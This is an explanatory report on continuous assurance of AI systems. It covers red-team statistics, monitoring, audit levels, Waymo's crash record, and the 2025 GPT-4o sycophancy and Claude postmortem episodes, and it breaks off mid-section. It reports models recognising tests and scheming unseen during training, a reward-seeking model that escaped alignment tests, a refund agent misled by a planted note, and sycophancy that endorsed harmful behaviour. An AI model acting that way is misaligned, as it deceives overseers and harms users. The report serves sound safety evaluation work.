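# Continuous AI assurance: what ongoing access, monitoring and incident evidence add to one-off evaluation

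## What a one-off evaluation shows and what continuous assurance adds

Continuous assurance keeps a judgement about the safety of an artificial intelligence (AI) system up to date. Developers, outside evaluators or regulators gather evidence for as long as people build, change and use the system, and they revise their conclusions when the evidence or the system changes. One-off evaluation, also called point-in-time evaluation, is the more familiar practice. It tests one version of a system over a limited period, and the result applies to that version. Most outside testing of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has been one-off. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators have typically queried a version of a model before its release, through an API, the interface by which one program calls another.

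Assurance means justified confidence in a stated claim about a system or its developer, for someone who cannot check the claim alone, such as a customer, an insurer or a ministry. Usage of "assurance" and "audit" varies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "assurance" for an ongoing process of improvement and associates "audit" with episodic inspections that follow outside pressure or a failure. But in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "auditing" for work that can include years of continuous monitoring.

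### A claim, its evidence and its period of validity

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the example, an imaginary developer claims that its chat assistant's safeguards stop people from using it to cause large-scale harm. Specifically, the claim is that with the safeguards on, the expected large-scale harm from the assistant stays below a threshold T. A claim that the safeguards are "strong" would be of little use, because no result could contradict it.

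Specialists in the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, people whose job is to attack the system, then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. Each member's results give a curve of time spent against requests fulfilled. The developer adjusts these curves for safeguards it assessed separately, such as account bans, and extrapolates them into one smooth trend line.

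A real attacker may put in far more effort than a red team can. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore recommends giving the red team extra advantages and keeping it separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that they do not share blind spots. Red teaming can then measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but the same paper acknowledges that relating this difficulty to overall risk still needs research.

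How much a clean result proves depends on the number of attempts behind it. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for linking test evidence to deployment decisions, gives an invented example: a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, and a check on the server that should reject any refund over a limit. Suppose that testers force n excessive refund attempts and none goes through. The upper end of the exact 95 per cent interval for the true failure rate is then

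1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The bound is 0.137 for 25 clean attempts and 0.060 for 60. The example sets 0.10 in advance as the highest acceptable bound for a small pilot, so 25 clean attempts leave the claim unresolved and 60 support it. A bound of 0.001 would require about 3,700 clean attempts. The formula also treats the attempts as a random sample of what the system will face, which a red team's attempts are not.

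Srivastava's scheme also addresses how long evidence holds. Each piece of evidence has a record that lists the exact configuration behind it (model, prompts, tools, permissions, controls), the test conditions, a review date and the changes that would invalidate it. The record also rates how much the evidence depends on each component. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor change requires a new test, and even a patch requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. For a peripheral component, only a major change prompts a review.

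For the misuse claim, this would mean that replacing the filter that screens harmful requests voids the red team's result the same day. The claim goes back to "unresolved", not "false", because the new filter may well be better but nobody has shown that it is. Srivastava offers all this as a specification and has not tested it on a real system.

### Why a sound result lapses

A one-off evaluation can become outdated, most obviously because the system changes. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies that use AI, describes a case in which the company changes nothing but its provider quietly updates the underlying model. Even if the model stays the same, there can be what Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift, meaning changes to the model's standing instructions, its input and output filters, the tools it may call, or the routing of requests among several models. Relaxing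 one filter threshold or switching on one tool can make misuse materially easier. If an evaluator tests a staging copy without confirming that it matches the live product, the result may be correct for that copy but not apply to the system people use.

Use can also change while the system stays exactly as it was. A test result is an average over the situations in the test, whereas the failure rate in service depends on the operating profile, the mix of situations that the system meets and how often it meets each:

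failure rate in use = Σ (share of situation i) × (failure rate in situation i)

An assistant that fails on 0.1 per cent of routine requests and 10 per cent of difficult ones will fail about 0.2 per cent of the time if difficult requests make up 1 per cent of traffic. If a new group of customers raises that share to 10 per cent, the failure rate rises to about 1.1 per cent, more than five times as high, even though the model has not changed. Brundage and colleagues count shifts in user behaviour among the reasons an accurate audit conclusion can mislead within days or weeks.

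A test result can fail to carry over to real use even when nothing has changed, because the test never resembled that use. In 3 of 20 trials in Srivastava's example, a note planted in a document led the refund agent to attempt a refund above its limit, while its written reply to the customer could look correct. Testers who graded only the replies would have missed the problem, however careful they were.

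Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, adds a further difficulty with capable models. Charnock and colleagues cite a measurement of how often o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, said that it was being tested. The rate rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one phase of training. A model that notices a test may not behave differently, so the figure shows that test results could be misleading, but not by how much. Charnock and colleagues also cite Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking Anthropic model. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

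### What access, monitoring and incidents reveal

Ongoing access is an evaluator's standing right to see systems, records and staff without negotiating each visit. It covers material that never leaves the developer's premises, including versions of a model from partway through training. These versions matter because a model's tendency to scheme, or covertly pursue another goal while appearing to follow instructions, can grow during training and then disappear from view. The model may stop writing out the relevant reasoning or learn to word it innocently. Charnock and colleagues draw this from work by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and conclude that testing only the finished model could miss the tendency. Access to staff and meetings also shows whether people follow the written procedure when deciding on a release. But employees may censor themselves in front of an evaluator,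 and access to the developer does not show what customers will do with the product.

Monitoring is the automatic or human review of what a system does in real use. Some behaviour emerges only in situations that training didn't cover. Other behaviour, such as a slight but systematic influence on users, becomes visible only across a great many conversations. Charnock and colleagues describe one method in which AI graders review large numbers of transcripts to compute totals, while people read a small sample.

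A monitor is only as good as its coverage and its recall, the share of real cases of bad behaviour that it detects. Srivastava adds the rule that silence from a part of the system nobody monitors counts as unresolved and never as evidence of safety. Detection also prevents nothing by itself. Let d be the chance that the monitor detects a failure, t the chance that someone then intervenes in time, and c the chance that the intervention contains the failure. The probability that a failure leads to harm then falls to a fraction

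1 − d·t·c

of what it was. With d = 0.9, t = 0.5 and c = 0.8, a monitor with excellent recall still leaves 64 per cent of the harm in place. The formula assumes that contained failures do no harm and that the failures which slip through are no more dangerous than the rest, and a monitor that mostly catches harmless cases will do worse than it predicts.

Incident evidence consists of records of harm, near misses and unauthorised actions, with the logs that investigators need to explain them. It can reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for. It also shows whether anyone noticed a real event, whether they passed the matter on, and whether the repair held. But it arrives late and covers only what somebody noticed. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic at first failed to detect several incidents that arose in its own security testing. Detection lag, the time between an event and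 its discovery by someone able to act on it, is therefore worth recording for every incident. In Srivastava's scheme, a team has learned from an incident only when it has changed at least one part of the evaluation, for example by discarding older evidence that the incident contradicts.

### Schedules, and why frequent testing is not enough

An evaluator can use these sources on several schedules, and Charnock and colleagues discuss the merits of each. An ad hoc assessment happens when the developer and evaluator both want one. It is easy to arrange and suits a first trial, but developers may be most willing to invite scrutiny when they expect good results. A periodic assessment happens at regular intervals, such as every three months, and lets the evaluator check whether earlier faults are gone, but it also gives the developer time to tidy up beforehand.

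Event-based assessment starts when an agreed trigger occurs, such as a jump in capability, new permissions for AI agents or a serious incident. This directs scarce evaluators to the moments that matter most. But many triggers are visible only inside the company, so the evaluator depends on the developer to report them. Some triggers are also the very harm that assurance should have prevented. Unannounced visits, which nuclear safeguards inspectors and food hygiene officers already make, let evaluators see ordinary working conditions, but they are awkward to arrange where visitors need vetting and special equipment.

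In a continuous assessment, the evaluator stays permanently, as the American nuclear regulator does by stationing at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Charnock and colleagues think that frontier AI already warrants continuous assessment, and that shorter reviews do not give equivalent assurance because systems change between reviews. They accept that a permanent presence costs more and may bring evaluators too close to the companies they assess. They also accept that periodic reviews might do as well where systems change slowly, though they expect such cases to be rare. They base their argument on reasoning and on precedent from other industries. Of the two assessments inside AI companies that they describe, one lasted three weeks and the other six days, so nobody has yet compared the schedules directly.

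Running the same test every night would not close those gaps. *AI Assurance* recommends an automatic pipeline that repeats the evaluation whenever the code, model version or prompt changes, which should catch many faults that a developer introduces. It will not detect a change in the users, because the test questions stay the same. And if a model behaves well because it recognises the test, repeating the test only narrows the margin of error around a wrong result.

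Assurance can be continuous with few tests. Srivastava writes that evidence has "a validity period, not a refresh rate". Monitoring runs all the time, reviews and deliberate attacks on the controls each follow their own schedule, and reassessment happens when there is a relevant change. In the refund example, a small edit to the prompt invalidates none of the evidence. A major model update invalidates the test of the refund limit but not the drill that measured detection speed, because the drill never depended on the model. The saving in tests is real only if someone has listed the dependencies correctly. The scheme also does not model the cumulative effect of many small patches, and it leaves each organisation to set its own limit on them.

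An evaluation can cover a longer period without providing a live view, as SOC 2 reports show. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls over matters such as security and privacy. The Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) explains that a Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the company's description of its system is fair and whether its controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked, along with the accountant's tests and their results. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ties Type 1 to a specific point in time and Type 2 to a review period that is typically twelve months. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) likewise describes Type 2 as covering the controls "throughout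 the specified period".

For a misuse filter, the equivalent of Type 1 would be a finding that the filter exists and is sensibly designed. The equivalent of Type 2 would be a finding that it worked from January to December. The second is much more informative, but it doesn't tell a customer who reads it the following March whether the filter has worked since December.

### Levels of assurance and rates of change

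Outsiders who read an audit's conclusion need to know how far they can rely on it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. At each higher level, the auditor spends more time, has more access, and takes fewer of the company's statements on trust.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Example of a conclusion | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
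| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, sample logs, past incidents, interviews across departments | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and safety-related communications | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply |
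| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits on further training, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Assurance becomes more continuous at higher levels. AAL-1 conclusions go out of date quickly, an AAL-2 auditor verifies that the model under examination is the one the company has deployed, and from AAL-3 upward automated monitoring runs for years. Because the levels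 combine duration and depth on a single scale, a long engagement with shallow access has no obvious place on it.

Auditors should check things more often the faster they change, so even the higher levels do not require checking everything all the time. A claim about governance, such as that a named executive must approve every release, needs a thorough review once or twice a year. A claim about the live product, such as that the running misuse filter is the one the auditors tested, needs automatic monitoring that raises an alert as soon as the configuration differs from the approved one. Training runs, releases and serious incidents fall in between, and auditors review them as they occur.

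Brundage and colleagues note that speed of change is not the only consideration, and Srivastava ranks checks mainly by how bad the consequences of a failure would be. The top tier gets a daily check of the monitoring signal, a weekly human review, a monthly retest of the controls and a permission to operate that expires after at most 90 days. The bottom tier gets a monthly check and an annual retest. Ranking by consequences can lead to a different schedule from ranking by speed. For example, an emergency shutdown mechanism may go unchanged for years, so a rule based on speed alone would leave it until the annual review, and a failure could go unnoticed until then.

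Both approaches need someone to decide which changes are material, meaning that they could make an earlier conclusion false. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what should reopen a finding about AI, such as how large a gain in capability. Their proposal for certificates that lapse automatically depends on having an answer. Behaviour can also shift so gradually that no single update would cross a threshold, even if one existed.

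## Driverless cars and what a record of operation can prove

Driverless taxis have the longest public record of any AI system that acts with no person at the controls. Most of that record comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Statisticians have worked out in some detail which claims such a record can support, and the answer depends mostly on how rare the failure is.

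### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system goes through n independent trials, each with the same unknown chance p of failure. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have been only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

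p ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 per cent, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1 per cent. The formula used for the refund agent gave slightly higher limits because it came from a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5 per cent at each end instead of 5 per cent at one. Under either formula, a system with a true failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing the trials without a failure. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent probability of lying below the limit.

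For cars, each mile can count as a trial. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, examines how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are no deadlier than the average driver. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

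That is the favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. With deaths occurring at a realistic rate, showing that the cars are 20 per cent better than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, according to the RAND analysis, or more than two centuries of driving by the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

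Frequent failures take far fewer miles to measure. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) read from the RAND graph that about a million miles would be enough to measure the overall crash rate. A hundred cars could drive that in a year at 10,000 miles each. Bishop added that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which stop many crashes from becoming fatal. The crash rate he suggests measuring helps estimate the death rate only if minor crashes predict serious ones.

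### Starting from prior confidence

Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, published the classic statements of this obstacle for safety-critical software in 1993. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) summarises the argument that some systems need such high reliability that failure-free testing alone would take an infeasible amount of time. Under the zero-failure bound, a single machine would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years to support a limit of one failure in a billion hours. Ten thousand identical machines would still need 34 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

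Zhao, Strigini and colleagues offer a partial solution called conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which states how probable each failure rate is before testing, and updates it with the test results. Usually nobody can justify a complete prior, so analysts pick a convenient curve. When the record contains few or no failures, the shape of that curve can determine the result.

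The conservative method requires only a statement that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". It then searches all the priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the least final confidence in the claim. With a clean record, the worst case turns out to have just two possibilities. With probability θ, the car's failure rate is exactly ε. Otherwise it is barely above the limit p that the developer wants to claim. After n clean miles, confidence in the claim is then at least

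θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

An assessor might be 90 per cent confident, before any road testing, that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, but need to establish only that it is as safe as one. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to be 95 per cent confident, so driving has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10 per cent confident at the start has odds of 1 to 9, and needs 476 million miles without a death to reach 19 to 1, far more than RAND's figure.

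The saving therefore comes from what the assessor knew beforehand. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this knowledge could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify simple software by conventional means. But 90 per cent confidence in a hundredfold improvement is a strong belief to start from, and they acknowledge that how to support such beliefs needs further investigation. The method also never supports a limit stricter than ε, however many miles the cars drive without incident. Once deaths occur, it becomes much more demanding than the classical calculation. For the 20 per cent improvement, with 43 deaths on the record, it requires 79 billion miles rather than 5 billion.

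A developer who cannot prove the lifetime claim in advance can still limit the risk while evidence accumulates. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping". According to Salako and Muhammad's summary in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the developer releases the cars in stages, and the assessor calculates a conservative probability that the next limited stretch of driving will be free of failures. Safe operation in one stage raises that probability for the next. Bishop and colleagues consider the practice inevitable because safety claims have a non-negligible chance of being wrong, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

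All of these calculations need a log that separates one kind of failure from another. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor inside the car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log records only "failure", the assessor has to guess how many failures were of each kind, and Salako and Muhammad show that even attempts to guess cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even with a better log, analysts can't observe what would have happened if the monitor hadn't braked, so they have to simulate it to decide whether the braking was necessary.

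### Waymo's safety record

Waymo publishes its own analysis comparing its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It identifies crashes from the reports it must file with the government, publishes the mileage voluntarily, and lets anyone download the data. Its researchers have described the methods in peer-reviewed papers.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
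|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures for human drivers come from police records of passenger vehicle crashes on the same kinds of road in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly 74 per cent, instead of 82.

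Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies widely by type of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The figures are 93 and 7 for crashes with pedestrians, 65 and 9 for cyclists, and 43 and 8 for motorcyclists. The proportional gap is narrowest for front-to-rear collisions, at 169 and 88. Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it, so these figures include other drivers running into the back of a Waymo.

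Waymo calculates 95 per cent confidence intervals with exact methods for counts. The published rates imply about 183 injury crashes, which gives a narrow interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, far below the human rate of 3.77. They imply only about three crashes involving serious injury or death, against 58 for human drivers over the same distance. A count of three is compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. The cars are still clearly better than the benchmark on this measure, but the estimated 95 per cent reduction could easily be 85 or 99 per cent. The intervals account only for chance and would not reveal a badly chosen benchmark.

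Outside analysts have also found large reductions in crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million Waymo miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports 68 per cent fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The results differed sharply between cities. There were 76 per cent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

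Insurance data partly address some critics' objection that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an ordinary fleet that includes old ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92 per cent less frequent than for drivers overall and 90 per cent less frequent than for drivers of the latest generation of cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

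None of this establishes whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo includes deaths in the category "serious injury or worse" and does not compare them separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Even if nobody had died in any crash over those 271.3 million miles, the zero-failure bound would give an upper limit of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the 2013 average for American drivers. A single fatal crash would raise the limit to 1.75. The American average is also a poor benchmark for city streets, since it covers every kind of road in the country.

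Waymo's researchers also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. An assessor could use such results to help set the prior confidence in a Bayesian calculation. However, humans caused these crashes, and software may cause other kinds of fatal crash.

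### A different mix of situations

The zero-failure bound applies only to the mix of operating conditions in which the record was collected. Crash rates can vary widely with those conditions. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

If the profile changes but no situation becomes more than r times as common, the overall failure rate can rise at most r-fold, because each situation's contribution grows by at most that factor. The limit of 3/n then becomes 3r/n. If the new profile includes a situation that was missing from the old one, no such r exists, and the old miles set no limit. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its five cities have little snow, so it would be weak evidence about freeways in a northern winter.

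Rare situations are hard to assess even when the profile stays the same. A situation that occurs once in a million miles has come up about 271 times in Waymo's record. Even if the cars had handled it correctly every time, the upper limit on the probability of failure would be 1.1 per cent per encounter. A fleet average does not reveal this, because a situation so rare hardly affects it. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, therefore estimates the failure probability separately for each kind of situation, though this leaves less data for each estimate.

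### Old miles and new software

Waymo's miles also come from many software releases. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that test miles support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them, and that every new version needs some road testing of its own.

How much this matters depends again on the type of failure. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Waymo added 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, or about 17 million a month. If a release served for one month without a death, the upper limit on its death rate, based on its own record, would be 18 per 100 million miles, more than sixteen times the human average. But a month would be enough to learn a good deal about injuries. Human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes over that distance,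 and Waymo's cars would have about 11 at their average rate. A release twice as dangerous as its predecessors would have about 22, a total that an equally safe release would rarely reach by chance.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old version's driving record supports the same claim about a new version, that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Their assessor holds the same prior beliefs about the old version as before, has seen it drive 69 million miles without a death, and has confidence φ that the new version is no worse.

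| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | Further miles without a death that the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

One per cent of doubt that the new version is as safe as the old one adds 19 million miles to the driving required. With 20 per cent of doubt, the new version needs more miles than the old one did when starting from scratch, because the assessor had strong independent grounds for trusting the old version but can only compare the new one with its predecessor. A very long clean record for the old version can even weaken the case for the new one. The method has to consider a worst case in which the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is not, and each additional clean mile by the old version makes that case more plausible relative to the others.

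The 99 per cent figure needs evidence to support it, and a history of improvement is not enough. An earlier paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo data on disengagements, the moments when a human test driver takes over. The 2020 paper recommends such models for planning tests but warns against using them to decide whether a car is safe. An update can end a trend of improvement, and the model would not reflect the change until the next failure. Disengagements also depend on the test drivers, who may trust the software more as it improves and step in less often when they should.

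Waymo pools the crash data from all its releases because, it says, dividing the data would weaken the statistics. It assesses each new release separately against its own acceptance criteria before deployment, then uses the crash record to check whether that process works. This approach is sensible, but it gives the public good evidence only that Waymo's releases have been safer than human drivers on average, and much less evidence about the release now on the road.

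### Crash reports and what they leave out

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required operators of automated vehicles to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The reporting threshold is low. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 Waymo crashes in six months under a definition that covers any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. In 41 per cent of the crashes Waymo has analysed for severity, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour.

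The order does not require companies to publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most operators. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around this by comparing the mix of crash types with that of human drivers. This comparison can show where a system is relatively weak, but it is easy to misread. In Waymo's data, front-to-rear collisions make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes and about 17 per cent of those expected of human drivers. Waymo has about half as many of these collisions as human drivers would over the same distance, but without the mileage their larger share would look like a serious fault.

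The IIHS researchers had to judge from the same reports which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They estimated that only 22 per cent of the 736 reported crashes met that standard. They could calculate a crash rate only because Waymo volunteers its mileage, and they think the present system offers no practical way to continue the comparison as fleets grow.

Events without contact fall outside the definition. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's report that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down unusual cases. Waymo's school bus violations in Austin, Texas, are a good example. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that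 the Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and public schools in Atlanta recorded another six. In one case a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said none of the Austin events involved a collision, so they had no effect on its injury rates.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo changed the software and told the agency that every affected car had the fix by 17 November, according to the agency filing cited in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). In a letter dated 20 November, the school district reported five incidents that month after software updates meant to solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but the company refused, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe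 Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Waymo filed a formal recall in December. By late January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* put the total number of incidents in Austin at two dozen or more.

One of the later cases shows why a software fix may not have been enough. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), citing preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reports that the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A test of the driving software alone, with every question to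 the assistant answered correctly, would have missed this failure. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers did not set a high standard for comparison.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, so the fix did not end the violations. It is harder to tell whether the fix reduced them, because the total number of incidents is not public, the period after the fix may be much longer than the period before it, and schools were by then watching for Waymo cars. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

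The right data would settle this question quickly. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. By the zero-failure bound, 30,000 encounters without a violation would put the upper limit on the violation rate at one in 10,000, and the fleet could reach that number within weeks or a few months. Someone would have to review every encounter on one software version and correct the limit for any violations the review missed.

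The accuracy of incident reports also depends on the company that writes them. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along underneath. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. The dragging was the most important part for judging the software, because another driver had set off the collision but the taxi's software had made it move again. A table of crashes would show one injury crash with or without the dragging, so an outsider would have needed the car's video or logs to notice the omission.

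## Two episodes of 2025 in which faulty chat models passed their tests

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each released changes that made their chat products worse. The usual tests did not detect the problem in either case, and user complaints helped expose it. Unlike a car crash, a decline in a chat model leaves no damage that outsiders can count, only more text, most of which looks normal. Almost everything the public knows about the causes comes from the two companies.

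### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, seeking people's approval at the expense of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Bloomberg reported an exchange, repeated in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations and ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

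OpenAI builds such updates by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the ratings probably made the model even more sycophantic. In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

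Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, generally looked good. The results of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI compared ratings, preferences and usage, also looked good. The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said the model "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for a while and had research under way on emotional reliance. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

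The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared because its measures included thumbs ratings, which the update had also used as a reward. A model trained to win approval will tend to get good ratings whether or not its answers have improved.

The release began on Thursday 24 April. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model's behaviour was faulty. Late that night, staff tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days, and the product had 500 million weekly users.

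OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems such as deception, hallucination and personality block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the figures look good. Until then, it had mostly used its hallucination and deception tests to track progress. It planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates. The new release rule may matter more than the new tests, because a sycophancy test will not detect other faults that nobody has thought to measure.

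Sycophancy remained a problem after OpenAI restored the old version. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had since retired GPT-4o and credited GPT-5 with cutting sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. At least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o. Press reports have linked it to several suicides after long conversations, though they do not establish that it caused them. OpenAI had reversed a sudden worsening within days, but comparing each version with the previous one does little to show whether the previous one was good enough.

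### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to the systems that deliver the model to users. The model itself had not changed. Claude runs on several kinds of chip, and customers reach it through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so a fault can affect only some customers.

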